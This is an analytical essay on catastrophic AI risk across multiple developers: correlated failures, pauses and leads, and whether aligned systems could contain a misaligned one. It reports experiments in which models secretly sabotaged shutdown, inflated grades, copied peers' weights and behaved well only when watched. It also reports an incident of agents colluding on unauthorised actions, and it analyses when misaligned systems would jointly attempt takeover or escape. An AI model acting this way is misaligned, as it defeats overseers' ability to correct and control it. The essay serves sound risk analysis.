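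*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) poses the most serious challenge to this research. Even two models with nothing in common would both tend to pass easy questions and fail hard ones. When Jo and colleagues allowed for each question's difficulty, much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. They don't conclude that the models are independent, because a blind spot shared by every model in the sample would make the affected questions look hard. In a second experiment, OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when compared only with one another, but a correlation between them appeared as the researchers added other companies' models to the sample.

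Which explanation is right matters little for the choice between one developer and many. If alignment is so hard that every developer fails, the difficulty is a common cause of their failures, as in the example where nobody knows whether alignment is easy. The distinction matters more for remedies, since making developers less alike would help only if their similarity was the problem.

There is some evidence that models fail together less when they are less alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by compressing their written answers in pairs. If two models' answers take up less space together than apart, the models share patterns of writing, even when the meanings differ. On ten unrelated tests, the least similar pairs had about half as much excess correlation in their failures as the most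 similar pairs, though it was still above zero. A regulator that wanted independent developers might learn more from comparisons like this than from counting companies, but the study doesn't establish that making two models write differently would make them fail separately.

### From wrong answers to misaligned behaviour

None of these figures can be used directly as *ρ*. A test correlation comes from thousands of questions put to the same models, while *ρ* is about whether a few developers will each make one very large mistake. A model can get a legal question wrong without having any unwanted aim. Two developers can also both fail with systems that have entirely different aims, so agreement on the *same* wrong answer is the wrong kind of evidence. Test errors still show that separate companies produce models with many of the same weaknesses, so it is unlikely that their failures are fully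 independent.

Experiments on misbehaviour are more relevant. *MemeEconomy* (2026) tested ten models from several developers under normal and desperate economic conditions. All ten behaved worse under desperation, by an average of 14.8 percentage points, though the change was only 6.9 points for one small model from Mistral. Anthropic's blackmail tests gave broadly similar results.

Computer scientists at two University of California campuses found another widespread fault. For *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, they gave eight models from six developers routine jobs, such as grading another AI model's work or moving files off a server. Doing the job as instructed would have led to the other model's shutdown. Nobody told the models to prevent the shutdown, but all eight sometimes did, by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism, copying the other model's parameters to another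 server, or behaving well only when they thought somebody was watching.

The models protected other models in different ways. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a friendly colleague in 99.7% of trials, while Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly and call it unethical. An overseer can handle open refusal much more easily than secret sabotage, so the same underlying tendency could cause a failure at one company but only an open objection at another.

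These experiments probably exaggerate how alike developers are. Researchers choose scenarios that bring out misbehaviour, and a scenario that nearly every model fails shows little about when one would fail and another wouldn't. Details of the scenario also matter. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research in which scheming for self-preservation almost vanished when the instructions no longer stressed the goal's importance. The experiments on protecting other models didn't use such language, so that finding doesn't explain their results.

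The evidence supports a correlation well above zero and below one, but nobody has a good way to narrow it further. The 0.5 in the worked example is only an illustration. Even at a correlation of 0.1, having five developers instead of one would lower the chance of total failure only from 10% to 1%, compared with 0.001% if their failures were independent.

### Cooperation between misaligned systems

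Misaligned systems from different developers could cooperate even if the developers' failures had separate causes, so cooperation is a different risk from correlated failure. It would make the loss curve steeper, because two misaligned systems acting together could do more than twice the harm of one.

American and Chinese military systems cooperate against both governments in Cotra's example and in the scenario *AI 2027*. Cotra expects developers to train the two systems in broadly similar ways, which makes it more likely that both are misaligned. The systems cooperate because each would get more from dividing control with the other than from leaving people in charge.

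Whether one misaligned system would expose another depends on what it expects to gain from a joint takeover and what people offer it for exposing the plot. Suppose that two systems would split the gains from a takeover equally and get nothing if it failed, and that people credibly offer either one a tenth of those gains for exposing the plot. If the takeover has a 15% chance of success, joining it is worth 7.5% of the gains, so each system does better by exposing the other. At a 60% chance, joining is worth 30%, and neither would expose it. But if one system were much weaker and expected its partner to take nine-tenths of the gains, joining at the same 60% chance would be worth only 6% to it, and it would expose the plot. Rival systems are therefore most likely to check each other when a takeover would be difficult, or when one expects the other to take most of the gains.

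People who expect AI systems with different aims to hold one another back are relying on the weaker system's fear of the stronger one. They can point out that humans are built much alike and still fight wars and fail to strike bargains. Even identical copies of one system might each want resources for itself. But some researchers think AI systems could make agreements they were unable to break, or both pursue a compromise between their goals. If so, the weaker system would have less to fear, and people would lose a potential ally.

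Hubinger expected similar systems to cooperate especially easily. Deceptive systems that could coordinate would have no reason to reveal themselves by acting early. They could wait and all act at once, so people would get no warning to learn from. His critic thought people would still get warnings, because an incompetent system might try something and get caught, or researchers might demonstrate the deception themselves.

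Direct evidence of cooperation is limited. In *Colosseum* (2026), researchers gave two AI agents in a larger group a secret channel, without suggesting that they misuse it. With 58% of the models tested, the pair did better for itself than when all the agents communicated publicly. This is weak evidence because any gain counted, and roughly half the models might show one by chance. The figure rose to 79% when the researchers told the agents to pursue their joint reward.

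The shutdown experiments are more worrying if we hope rival systems will report one another, because models protected even AI colleagues they had worked badly with. But they don't seem to have acted out of loyalty to other AI systems. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the original study, confirmed the effect in five models, then replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade. The four models in that comparison protected the person about as much as the AI. A model that is reluctant to harm any colleague might refuse to join a plot against people, but it would still be a poor judge of whether another system should be shut down.

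AI agents have colluded outside the laboratory at least once, when the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face set up a message board among themselves and took unauthorised actions to help one another. They all belonged to one developer, so the incident is stronger evidence that one company's many copies can work together than that competing companies' systems would.

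## How long are the leads, and what can a leader do with one?

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can pause when its systems become dangerous, do safety work, and resume before anyone catches up. Doing so makes it less likely to fail, and it stays in first place. This is called spending a lead, and it is one of the main arguments for concentration, because a developer with close rivals has little time to pause. The plan requires a lead long enough to be useful and a leader willing to use it this way, and in late 2026 there is reason to doubt both.

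### How far apart are the developers?

Researchers usually measure a lead in months by looking up when the leader first scored as well as the follower's best model. They need a scale that covers several years of models, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one score. If the best score rises by a point a month and a follower is four points behind, the follower is about four months behind.

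Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models comes from this kind of comparison, while Epoch AI's longer estimate covers only hacking skills.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. He can see his own company's unreleased models but not his rivals', so these figures are informed estimates.

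Other estimates of China's position are percentages. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, that Chinese models trailed US models in performance by 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. The analysts pointed to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which had topped a global ranking for programming tasks that models complete on their own. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run newspaper China Daily, reports that the gap had fallen to about 3% by October.

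Converting a percentage gap into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. Suppose the leader scores 90 on a test and the follower scores 87. If the best score rises by three points a month, the follower is a month behind. If the test has little room left for improvement and the best score rises by a quarter of a point a month, the follower is a year behind. Gaps in scores also shrink as all models approach full marks, even if the followers aren't catching up. Kimi's results suggest that Chinese developers really have gained ground, but the fall to 3% doesn't show how many months ahead the Americans still are.

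None of these figures shows how long a rival would take to catch up if the leader stopped. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that this is the gap that matters. It divides China's capability into a homegrown part, which comes from its own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, espionage, the use of American models in research, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The paper focuses mostly on distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to prevent.

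Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind and half of its pace comes from American sources. If American companies paused development and cut off those sources, the Chinese developer would need about twelve months to catch up. If it could still distil their best models, it might need six months or less. A leader that wants time for safety work therefore has a reason to keep its strongest model private during a pause.

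### Why faster research makes a lead less useful

A measured lead is the time the leader took to get from the follower's present level to its own, which may be longer than the follower will need. A follower six months behind could cover the same ground in three months with AI tools that double its research speed, and it may rent those tools from the leader.

Even if a follower never closes the gap, the leader's head start becomes less useful for safety as the takeoff speeds up. Gan's model measures capability on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at its end. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the second half of the scale takes only about the last three. By the same equations, the first three months cover about 4% of the scale. A three-month lead near the end would therefore put the leader half the scale ahead, an enormous advantage in power, but leave only three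 months to learn how to make AI safe across that half. The lead would help more with safety if AI sped up safety research as much as everything else, but in Gan's main scenario safety knowledge grows at the same rate every month.

AI seems to have begun speeding up AI research. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) cites a November assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, of how far Anthropic has automated its own research. He considers the assessment substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. By one extrapolation he quotes, AI was already speeding up research as much as the forecast for March 2027 in the scenario *AI 2027*.

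### The value of a month

Gan describes the danger at any moment with a hazard equation, in which the hazard is the rate of catastrophe per month:

hazard = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *v*] × e^(−*S*)

Here *F* is the level of capability, *v* is the speed at which it rises, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, *h*, is the danger of having a system of that capability in use, and it builds up for as long as the system is in use. The second, *k*, is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises, so taking the same step more slowly doesn't make the step safer. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research cuts all later hazard by about 8%, and a year cuts it by 64%.

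The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Gan defines the value of a month as the amount by which *H* falls for each month that slower research adds to the takeoff. For three developers racing at full speed, this value is 0.083, so the first extra month lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

If safety knowledge doesn't grow, taking an extra month does more harm than good, because each step up in capability is as dangerous as before and the developer spends longer with a dangerous system in use. Gan finds that even developers under a common rule wouldn't slow down in that case.

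A complete stop works in a similar way. If progress after the pause goes at the speed it would have had anyway, the equation implies that stopping lowers the risk only when

hazard still ahead > monthly hazard of the present system ÷ monthly growth in safety knowledge

The table applies this to Gan's main scenario, treating the industry as one developer. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

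| Length of pause | Pause at the start of the takeoff | Pause halfway up the scale | Pause three-quarters of the way up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 72% | 74% | 78% |
| Three months | 66% | 72% | 82% |
| Six months | 57% | 70% | 86% |
| Twelve months | 40% | 67% | 90% |

The differences between the columns are more interesting than the levels, which are only illustrative. Gan chose the rate of learning so that a twelve-month pause would lower the risk to 40%, a figure that comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement. An early pause helps most because what is learned during it makes every later system safer, and because the present system is still fairly harmless. Three-quarters of the way up, the present system carries a hazard of 18% a month and the takeoff has only a month left, so pausing is more dangerous than finishing the takeoff.

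Most of that danger comes from keeping the system in use. If the developer shelved it during a three-month pause at the three-quarters point and still learned as quickly, the risk would fall to 71% instead of rising to 82%. A leader that stops late therefore has to stop using its best system as well as stop training the next one. This is awkward because safety researchers most want to study that same system.

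The case for stopping early assumes that researchers learn as much from weak models as from strong ones, which Amodei doubts. For a three-month pause at the halfway point to do as much good as one at the start, researchers would have to learn about twice as fast during the later pause, which is quite possible if he is right.

### Alexander, Buterin and Irving

In autumn 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the view that a company worried about AI should stop building it whatever its rivals do, and that its worried employees should quit. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Alexander's argument in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He therefore thinks much of humanity's chance of survival rests on a fallback,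 Plan C, and that a company that stopped on its own would ruin its part in that plan.

*Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes Plan C, in which safety-minded companies race now to get as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it at the last possible moment before the other companies catch up.

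They could use their lead over the fastest company outside the group. That lead might be several months if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all took part, but Anthropic alone would have only its lead over the other two. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, believes Anthropic is following a one-company version of the plan, which would end with Anthropic gambling on some decisive act once its AI was powerful enough. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use. In Gan's main scenario, a month lowers the risk by three percentage points at the start of the takeoff and by one at the halfway point.

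Racing to build a lead can also lose more time than it gains. It brings the takeoff forward, so the developer gives up early months to gain later ones. According to the table, a developer that gives up one month at the start would need to gain about three and a half months at the halfway point to make up for it. Plan C makes more sense if careless companies would use up the early months anyway, or if researchers learn much faster from very capable models.

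Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects mainly to the principle behind the plan. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. A company following Plan C reasons that AI is dangerous and that it is one of the good companies, so it should get there first. Any company can reason like this, including the ones Alexander wants to beat, and Buterin sees no practical difference between Plan C and an openly nationalist race. In Tan's model, a developer that thinks it is safer than its rivals has more reason to hurry, which supports Buterin's objection.

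Alexander answered that he too wants a bargain that benefits everyone. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that a pause agreed among the most safety-minded companies is only his second choice, after one that includes governments. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, which is a large concession because without an agreement Plan C is just a race.

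The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander argued against too weak a version of the unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving 2026) defends a pause that one company begins alone and ends if the others don't follow. The company would announce that it had stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research too. It would move staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. It would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, so it could begin without negotiating with anyone, then tighten the definition as others joined.

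A pause like this would use up only part of a leader's lead. A company with a three-month lead could stop for six weeks and, if no rival stopped too, resume with half its lead. If its rivals did stop, they could all stay stopped without losing their places. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, companies that can quickly see a rival stop may find it best to stop too, which gives some reason for hope.

Irving also disputes that a company would be easier to persuade to promise a pause if others pause than to pause outright. To keep a conditional promise, the company would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether its rivals had stopped. He says companies don't tend to act on that kind of evidence.

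Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that people should prepare in case a global pause fails, but doubts that reasonable calls to stop would hurt the fallback plan. Irving's version fits both positions better than the one Alexander attacked, because the company would keep its staff and most of its lead if the attempt failed.

### Would a leader really stop?

The companies have a poor record of keeping promises, having retreated from earlier commitments to pause. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, 2026), Nate Soares of MIRI argues that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match the danger its leaders describe. He says that a company that builds superintelligence because it expects to do so more safely than others takes on an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. He adds that Amodei changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him in September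 whether AI could kill all humans.

Both leading companies have nevertheless paused or delayed some work in 2026. OpenAI halted work on its most capable models for eleven days in the autumn. Anthropic has delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, no incident prompted the delay, and the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the post, adds that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to alignment and safety. These steps show that a company near the front will give up some progress for safety, but none of them comes close to using up a whole lead.

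Long leads are the most useful for safety, but a developer also loses the most by giving them up. In Gan's model, a developer that is a year ahead of two equally placed rivals has a 55% chance of winning the main commercial prize. If it uses up the whole lead, its chance falls to 33%. Using up a three-month lead lowers its chance only from 39% to 33%. The pattern is likely to hold wherever arriving early brings in customers, though these odds are not estimates of a real market.

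A leader would also have to recognise when to stop. It would probably have only ambiguous evidence of danger, of the kind Irving says companies ignore, while the system was earning more money and doing more of the company's research than any before it. A rule that sets the length of a delay in advance avoids that decision.

### Waiting periods and training delays

Amodei's November essay proposed a rule that would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. The aim is to stop AI systems from building their own successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic will try a shorter version on itself, a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, as quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

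Lifland estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's.

| Wait for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
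|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous.

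A six-week delay to training gains two or three days, while a two-week waiting period for every new model gains more than a month. The training delay happens once and holds up only one part of the work. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms in the meantime, so training can start in January with better methods. The waiting period recurs with every new model, and each time it delays that model's help in building the next.

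The wait doesn't stop research, though. Gould and Bostock explain that the company keeps working with the best model it has already cleared, which is only slightly behind the new one. Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last. During a 14-day wait, the company does as much work as the new model would allow in about nine days, so it loses only about five. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate us from the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits would then delay research by 28 days, or by 120 days if each lasted 60. The full calculation is more complicated, but its totals are close to these, at 37 and 126 days.

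Even if the delays fell entirely at the start of Gan's takeoff, where they would help most, three days would barely change the 75% risk. A 37-day delay would lower it to 71%, and a 126-day delay to 62%. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström compares the situation to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Anthropic offering to slow down to 85.

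Counting days undervalues the six-week training delay if Anthropic uses the time to make its model harder to steal, because a thief who took the parameters would immediately erase whatever lead Anthropic has. Lifland notes that the 14-day wait is also useful practice for a longer one, and he would like the legal minimum to be longer than 60 to 90 days.

How much delay a rule creates depends on its details. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety tests until a waiting period ends. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The developer could keep training the model during the wait, because a ban on training would give it a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Improvements in algorithms would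 also accumulate during such a ban and could be used as soon as it ended. The AI Futures Project has discussed a much stricter rule, under which only AI systems at least nine months old could help with AI research.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the 60 days only when the company releases the model to the public. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reports his argument that using a model to build its successor is riskier than selling it, so a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough to sell the model shouldn't use it for research. His rule would let outsiders examine a model before it was used to build the next one. It would also let rivals distil the model sooner, which would shorten the leader's lead.

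### Would a merger lengthen the American lead?

A rule that binds only American companies can slow them down by no more than their lead over China, unless they are willing to fall behind. Lifland favours a pause and negotiations. If those failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume AI development as slowly as the United States could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down. In that case, a longer lead would allow more safety work, and merging the American projects might lengthen the lead.

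According to Forethought, a single project could pool the companies' computing power, get further ahead, and then use its lead to go slowly when it mattered. In Gan's model, the pace of research grows with the square root of computing power, so merging four equal companies would double it. If the merged project devoted the same share of its computing power to research, it would finish the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18. Against a Chinese rival that started six months later and took 18 months, the American lead at the end would grow from 6 months to 13.

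The extra seven months would lower the risk only if the project used them for safety work. If it went through the takeoff in 11 months and continued without pausing, it would reach every level of capability with less safety knowledge than the separate companies would have had.

China could also respond by merging its own developers. If that doubled their pace, the lead would return to six months, and both countries would reach dangerous capabilities sooner. Forethought thinks China might centralise more quickly and efficiently, in which case the American lead would shrink. The American project might not double its pace either, because it would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer competing teams could mean fewer new ideas.

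Forethought doesn't know which of these effects would dominate, and doubts that a merger would make the United States much more likely to get there first. A merger that did lengthen the lead would also lengthen the period in which, if the leader's system turned out to be misaligned, no rival would have a system strong enough to contain it.

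## Could well-behaved AI systems contain a misaligned one?

If one developer's system turns out to be misaligned, other developers' systems could defend against it by closing the security holes it would use, watching for its attacks, and guarding the power grids and laboratories it might try to take over. Whether this would work depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them.

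The balance between attack and defence largely determines the shape of the loss curve. The curve starts flat if defence is easy enough for the other systems to contain a single failure, but rises steeply from the start if attack is so easy that one failure is enough to cause severe harm. Timing matters too, because a rival that needs a month to prepare its defence can't help if the attack comes in a week.

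### The lag-attack-defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the philosophers who preferred a large population of AI systems to a single one, built a model of whether the first very capable system would defeat the second. They assume that both systems seek power. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that hasn't completed its defence. The model has four durations:

- Takeoff time is how long a new system takes to start acting on its own and become able to attack or defend. This is narrower than Gan's takeoff, which covers the whole climb to superhuman research.
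- Lag time is how long after the first system's takeoff begins the second one's begins.
- Attack time is how long a system needs after its takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long a system needs after its takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

The first system can strike once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. The second is safe once the lag, its own takeoff time and its defence time have passed. The first system therefore prevails if

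takeoff time + attack time < lag time + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

attack time < lag time + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days and a defence takes 15. With a lag of 10 days, the follower completes its defence on day 25, five days before the attack. With a lag of 20 days, the follower would not finish until day 35, so the attack on day 30 disables it first.

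If both takeoffs lasted 100 days, all of these dates would be 100 days later and their order would not change. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the extra constraints of alignment might make an aligned system slightly less capable. If a well-behaved follower's takeoff lasted 110 days and a misaligned leader's lasted 100, even a 10-day lag would be too long, because the attack would come on day 130 and the follower would not be ready until day 135.

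Nobody knows these durations, so the philosophers also show how to use the model with probabilities. They calculate that the first system has at least a 92% chance of prevailing if we expect the lag to last months and attacks and defences to take days. The chance is only about 0.3% if we expect a lag of about 15 days, an attack that takes about 30 and a defence that takes about three, give or take a few days each.

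They suspect that the first system would usually win, because attacking may be quicker than defending, and the lag between the first system and the next may be longer than either. The leading American companies are now a few months apart. If that gap persisted, a follower could defend itself only if attacking took a few months longer than defending.

### Whose failure matters

A misaligned follower could also attack a well-behaved leader. Its attack succeeds if the lag plus the attack time is shorter than the leader's defence time. With this second condition, the model shows when a failure is contained.

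Suppose two developers each have an independent 10% chance of failing. Suppose also that a misaligned system always attacks, and that people are safe as long as a well-behaved system survives. With only one developer, the risk would be 10%.

| | Lag of 10 days | Lag of 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Attack takes 30 days, defence 15 | 1% (both must fail) | 10% (only the leader's failure matters) |
| Attack takes 15 days, defence 30 | 19% (either failure is enough) | 10% (only the leader's failure matters) |

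A second developer changes the risk only if it trails the first by less than the difference between attack time and defence time. In that case, it makes the world much safer if defence is quicker and nearly twice as dangerous if attack is quicker. If it trails by more, the first developer's system can defeat the second's but not the other way round, so the risk is the same as with one developer.

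A loss curve based only on how many developers fail therefore omits which ones fail. A failure by the leader can be fatal even when a failure by any other developer would be harmless. Governments that want rivals to check the leader would have to keep them close behind it, and they should want this only if they believe defence is quicker than attack.

### The two sides of a long lead

A long lead lets a careful developer slow down for safety work, but if the developer's system is misaligned, the lead also gives that system a period when no one can resist it. Both effects depend on how much of its lead the developer has left when it builds a dangerous system.

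Suppose the leader is six months ahead and has a 20% chance of failing. Each month it spends on safety work cuts that chance by 8% of its current value. It does this work before building the dangerous system, so each month of work shortens its lead by a month. The follower also has a 20% chance of failing, independent of the leader's. It can contain the leader's system if its own system is well behaved and its defence is ready in time. The table shows only the risk from the leader's system.

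| Months spent on safety | Months of lead left | Leader's chance of failing | Risk if defence is three months quicker than attack | Risk if attack is quicker than defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 2 | 14% | 2.9% | 14% |
| 6 | 0 | 12% | 2.4% | 12% |

When defence is quicker, spending four months on safety work instead of two cuts the risk by more than four-fifths, mostly because the follower has time to catch up. When attack is quicker, only the safety work itself helps. A lead is therefore most dangerous when the developer keeps it and its rivals could otherwise have defended themselves. When attack is quicker, keeping some of the lead has the one advantage of protecting a well-behaved leader from a misaligned follower.

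If the leader builds the system first and then spends four months studying it, a misaligned system has those four months to escape while its rivals are still far behind. This makes it more dangerous to pause after building the system than before. Such an escape would count as takeoff under Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's definition, which includes systems that get loose through their own efforts.

A leader's system might also be able to extend its lead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a policy paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that a country far enough ahead could interfere with its adversaries' AI development. It adds that a misaligned American superintelligence could disempower both the United States and China. A misaligned system that could interfere in the same way would presumably try to stop its rivals from completing a defence.

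Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally. This would help against a company that wanted to keep its strongest AI for itself, because the police and the army could buy the same model. It would help much less against misalignment, because customers would be getting copies of the system they needed protection from. Only a separately trained system of similar strength would be an independent check.

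### More rivals and reluctant attackers

The simple model has eight assumptions. There are only two systems, both know which is ahead, the first always attacks, and the second always defends. An attack fails only against a completed defence, there is one round of conflict, neither system knows what the other has chosen, and they can't settle their differences by bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax the first four, and the results support the case for many developers more than the simple model's do.

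A system that can choose whether to attack has to weigh victory against the consequences of failing. Suppose it values victory at 100, living alongside its rivals at 50, and a failed attack at 0. It attacks if its chance of winning is above 50%. If its rivals would punish a failed attack severely enough to make that outcome worth −50, it attacks only if its chance is above 67%.

More rivals also lower the attacker's chance of winning, because it has to defeat all of them. If it has an independent 80% chance of beating each one, its chance of beating four is only 41%. With the values above, it would attack one rival but not four. The chances probably aren't independent, however, since a flaw in software that all four use could make them all vulnerable at once.

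A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to put its own defense first, because a stronger rival may already be preparing an attack. The philosophers therefore suggest limiting what AI systems can learn about one another's capabilities. This would be hard while companies publish benchmark scores, and secrecy could backfire by preventing a bargain that would have kept the peace.

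Limiting the systems' resources could also help. In one of the philosophers' examples, an attack takes 100 days and a defence takes 50, but the defender is 51 days behind, so the attacker wins by one day. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the defender is ready after 126. The slowdown helps the defender because the lag is still 51 days.

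### Bargains and a stronger leader

A commenter on the draft of the philosophers' paper objected that AI systems might make unbreakable agreements instead of fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that bargaining fails when each side has private information and a reason to lie about it, or when neither can trust the other to keep a promise. A follower would have little reason to make concessions, because the other side could still attack it afterwards. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein develops this argument for conflict between AI and people. He argues that both obstacles are especially likely there, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

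If such agreements are possible, a well-behaved follower could bargain for human safety, but two misaligned systems would have no reason to.

The commenter also expected more realistic models to favour the leader, because it could use its extra information and resources in ways that a choice between "attack" and "defend" doesn't capture. This criticism of the simple model seems right to me, since the model gives the leader no advantage except time.

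Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a year-long takeoff in which progress is slow for nine months and fast for the last three. A leader with a six-month head start reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival enters the fast phase. In the lag-attack-defence model this makes no difference, because a completed defence stops any attacker, however strong. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff does matter if an attacker's strength affects the odds of stopping it.

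Even a follower that survives may not protect anyone else. The model draws on cybersecurity, where a system can patch itself and be safe, but its creators say that a conflict between AI and humanity would be more like a conventional war. A well-behaved system would have to defend billions of people as well as its own computers, which would probably take far longer than patching itself.

### When both sides get stronger

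Better AI helps attackers and defenders alike, so it isn't obvious which side gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe worked this out for software flaws with a simple model. A program has *N* unknown flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, and the defender independently finds *D* and fixes them. The number of flaws that the attacker can expect to use is

usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has nine it can use. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, it has nine again, and if each finds all 100, it has none. So as both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in the line and large ones can cover the whole front.

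Defence catches up with attack only if it can win wherever it is fully prepared and can prepare everywhere. Missile defence probably fails the second requirement, because interceptors sometimes miss and a ship can launch only so many. If each incoming missile meets one interceptor that works 90% of the time, then on average one missile gets through in an attack of 10, and 100 get through in an attack of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think defensive drones might do better because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

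The software model is encouraging if AI systems are closely matched, but less so if one is ahead. If the leading system were misaligned and found all 100 flaws, while its rival fixed only 90, ten would remain, and one might be enough. The defender must also find flaws faster than programmers or AI systems add new ones.

Similarity between models could help well-behaved systems contain a misaligned one. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that defenders benefit when they tend to discover the same flaws as attackers, because they then fix the ones the attackers would have used. Shared training makes developers likely to fail together, but it may also make their systems better at guarding against one another's attacks.

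History offers some reassurance, though it is hard to interpret. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* reports Maxwell Tabarrok's argument that attack and defence have both improved greatly in computing and biology over the past century without much change in the balance between them. His evidence includes a graph of deaths in conflict. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that such deaths don't measure the balance. For example, deaths may be low because nobody dares to start a war, even if attacking would be easy.

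### Cybersecurity in 2026

Attackers and defenders both already use AI in computer security. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine cheap, capable open models with automated hacking tools that security testers designed to probe defences. These tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and learn from their failures immediately.

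However, they have not found new kinds of weakness. The agency says that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The tools are also noisy and so easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier. On this evidence, organisations with good security can still defend themselves, but AI increases the risk for those without it. It can find in minutes a forgotten password or an unprotected connection that might previously have gone unnoticed for years.

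*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks up to that point. Attacks have risen since then. Patches also protect only the organisations that install them. The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI tools would increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes, and that seems to be roughly what is happening.

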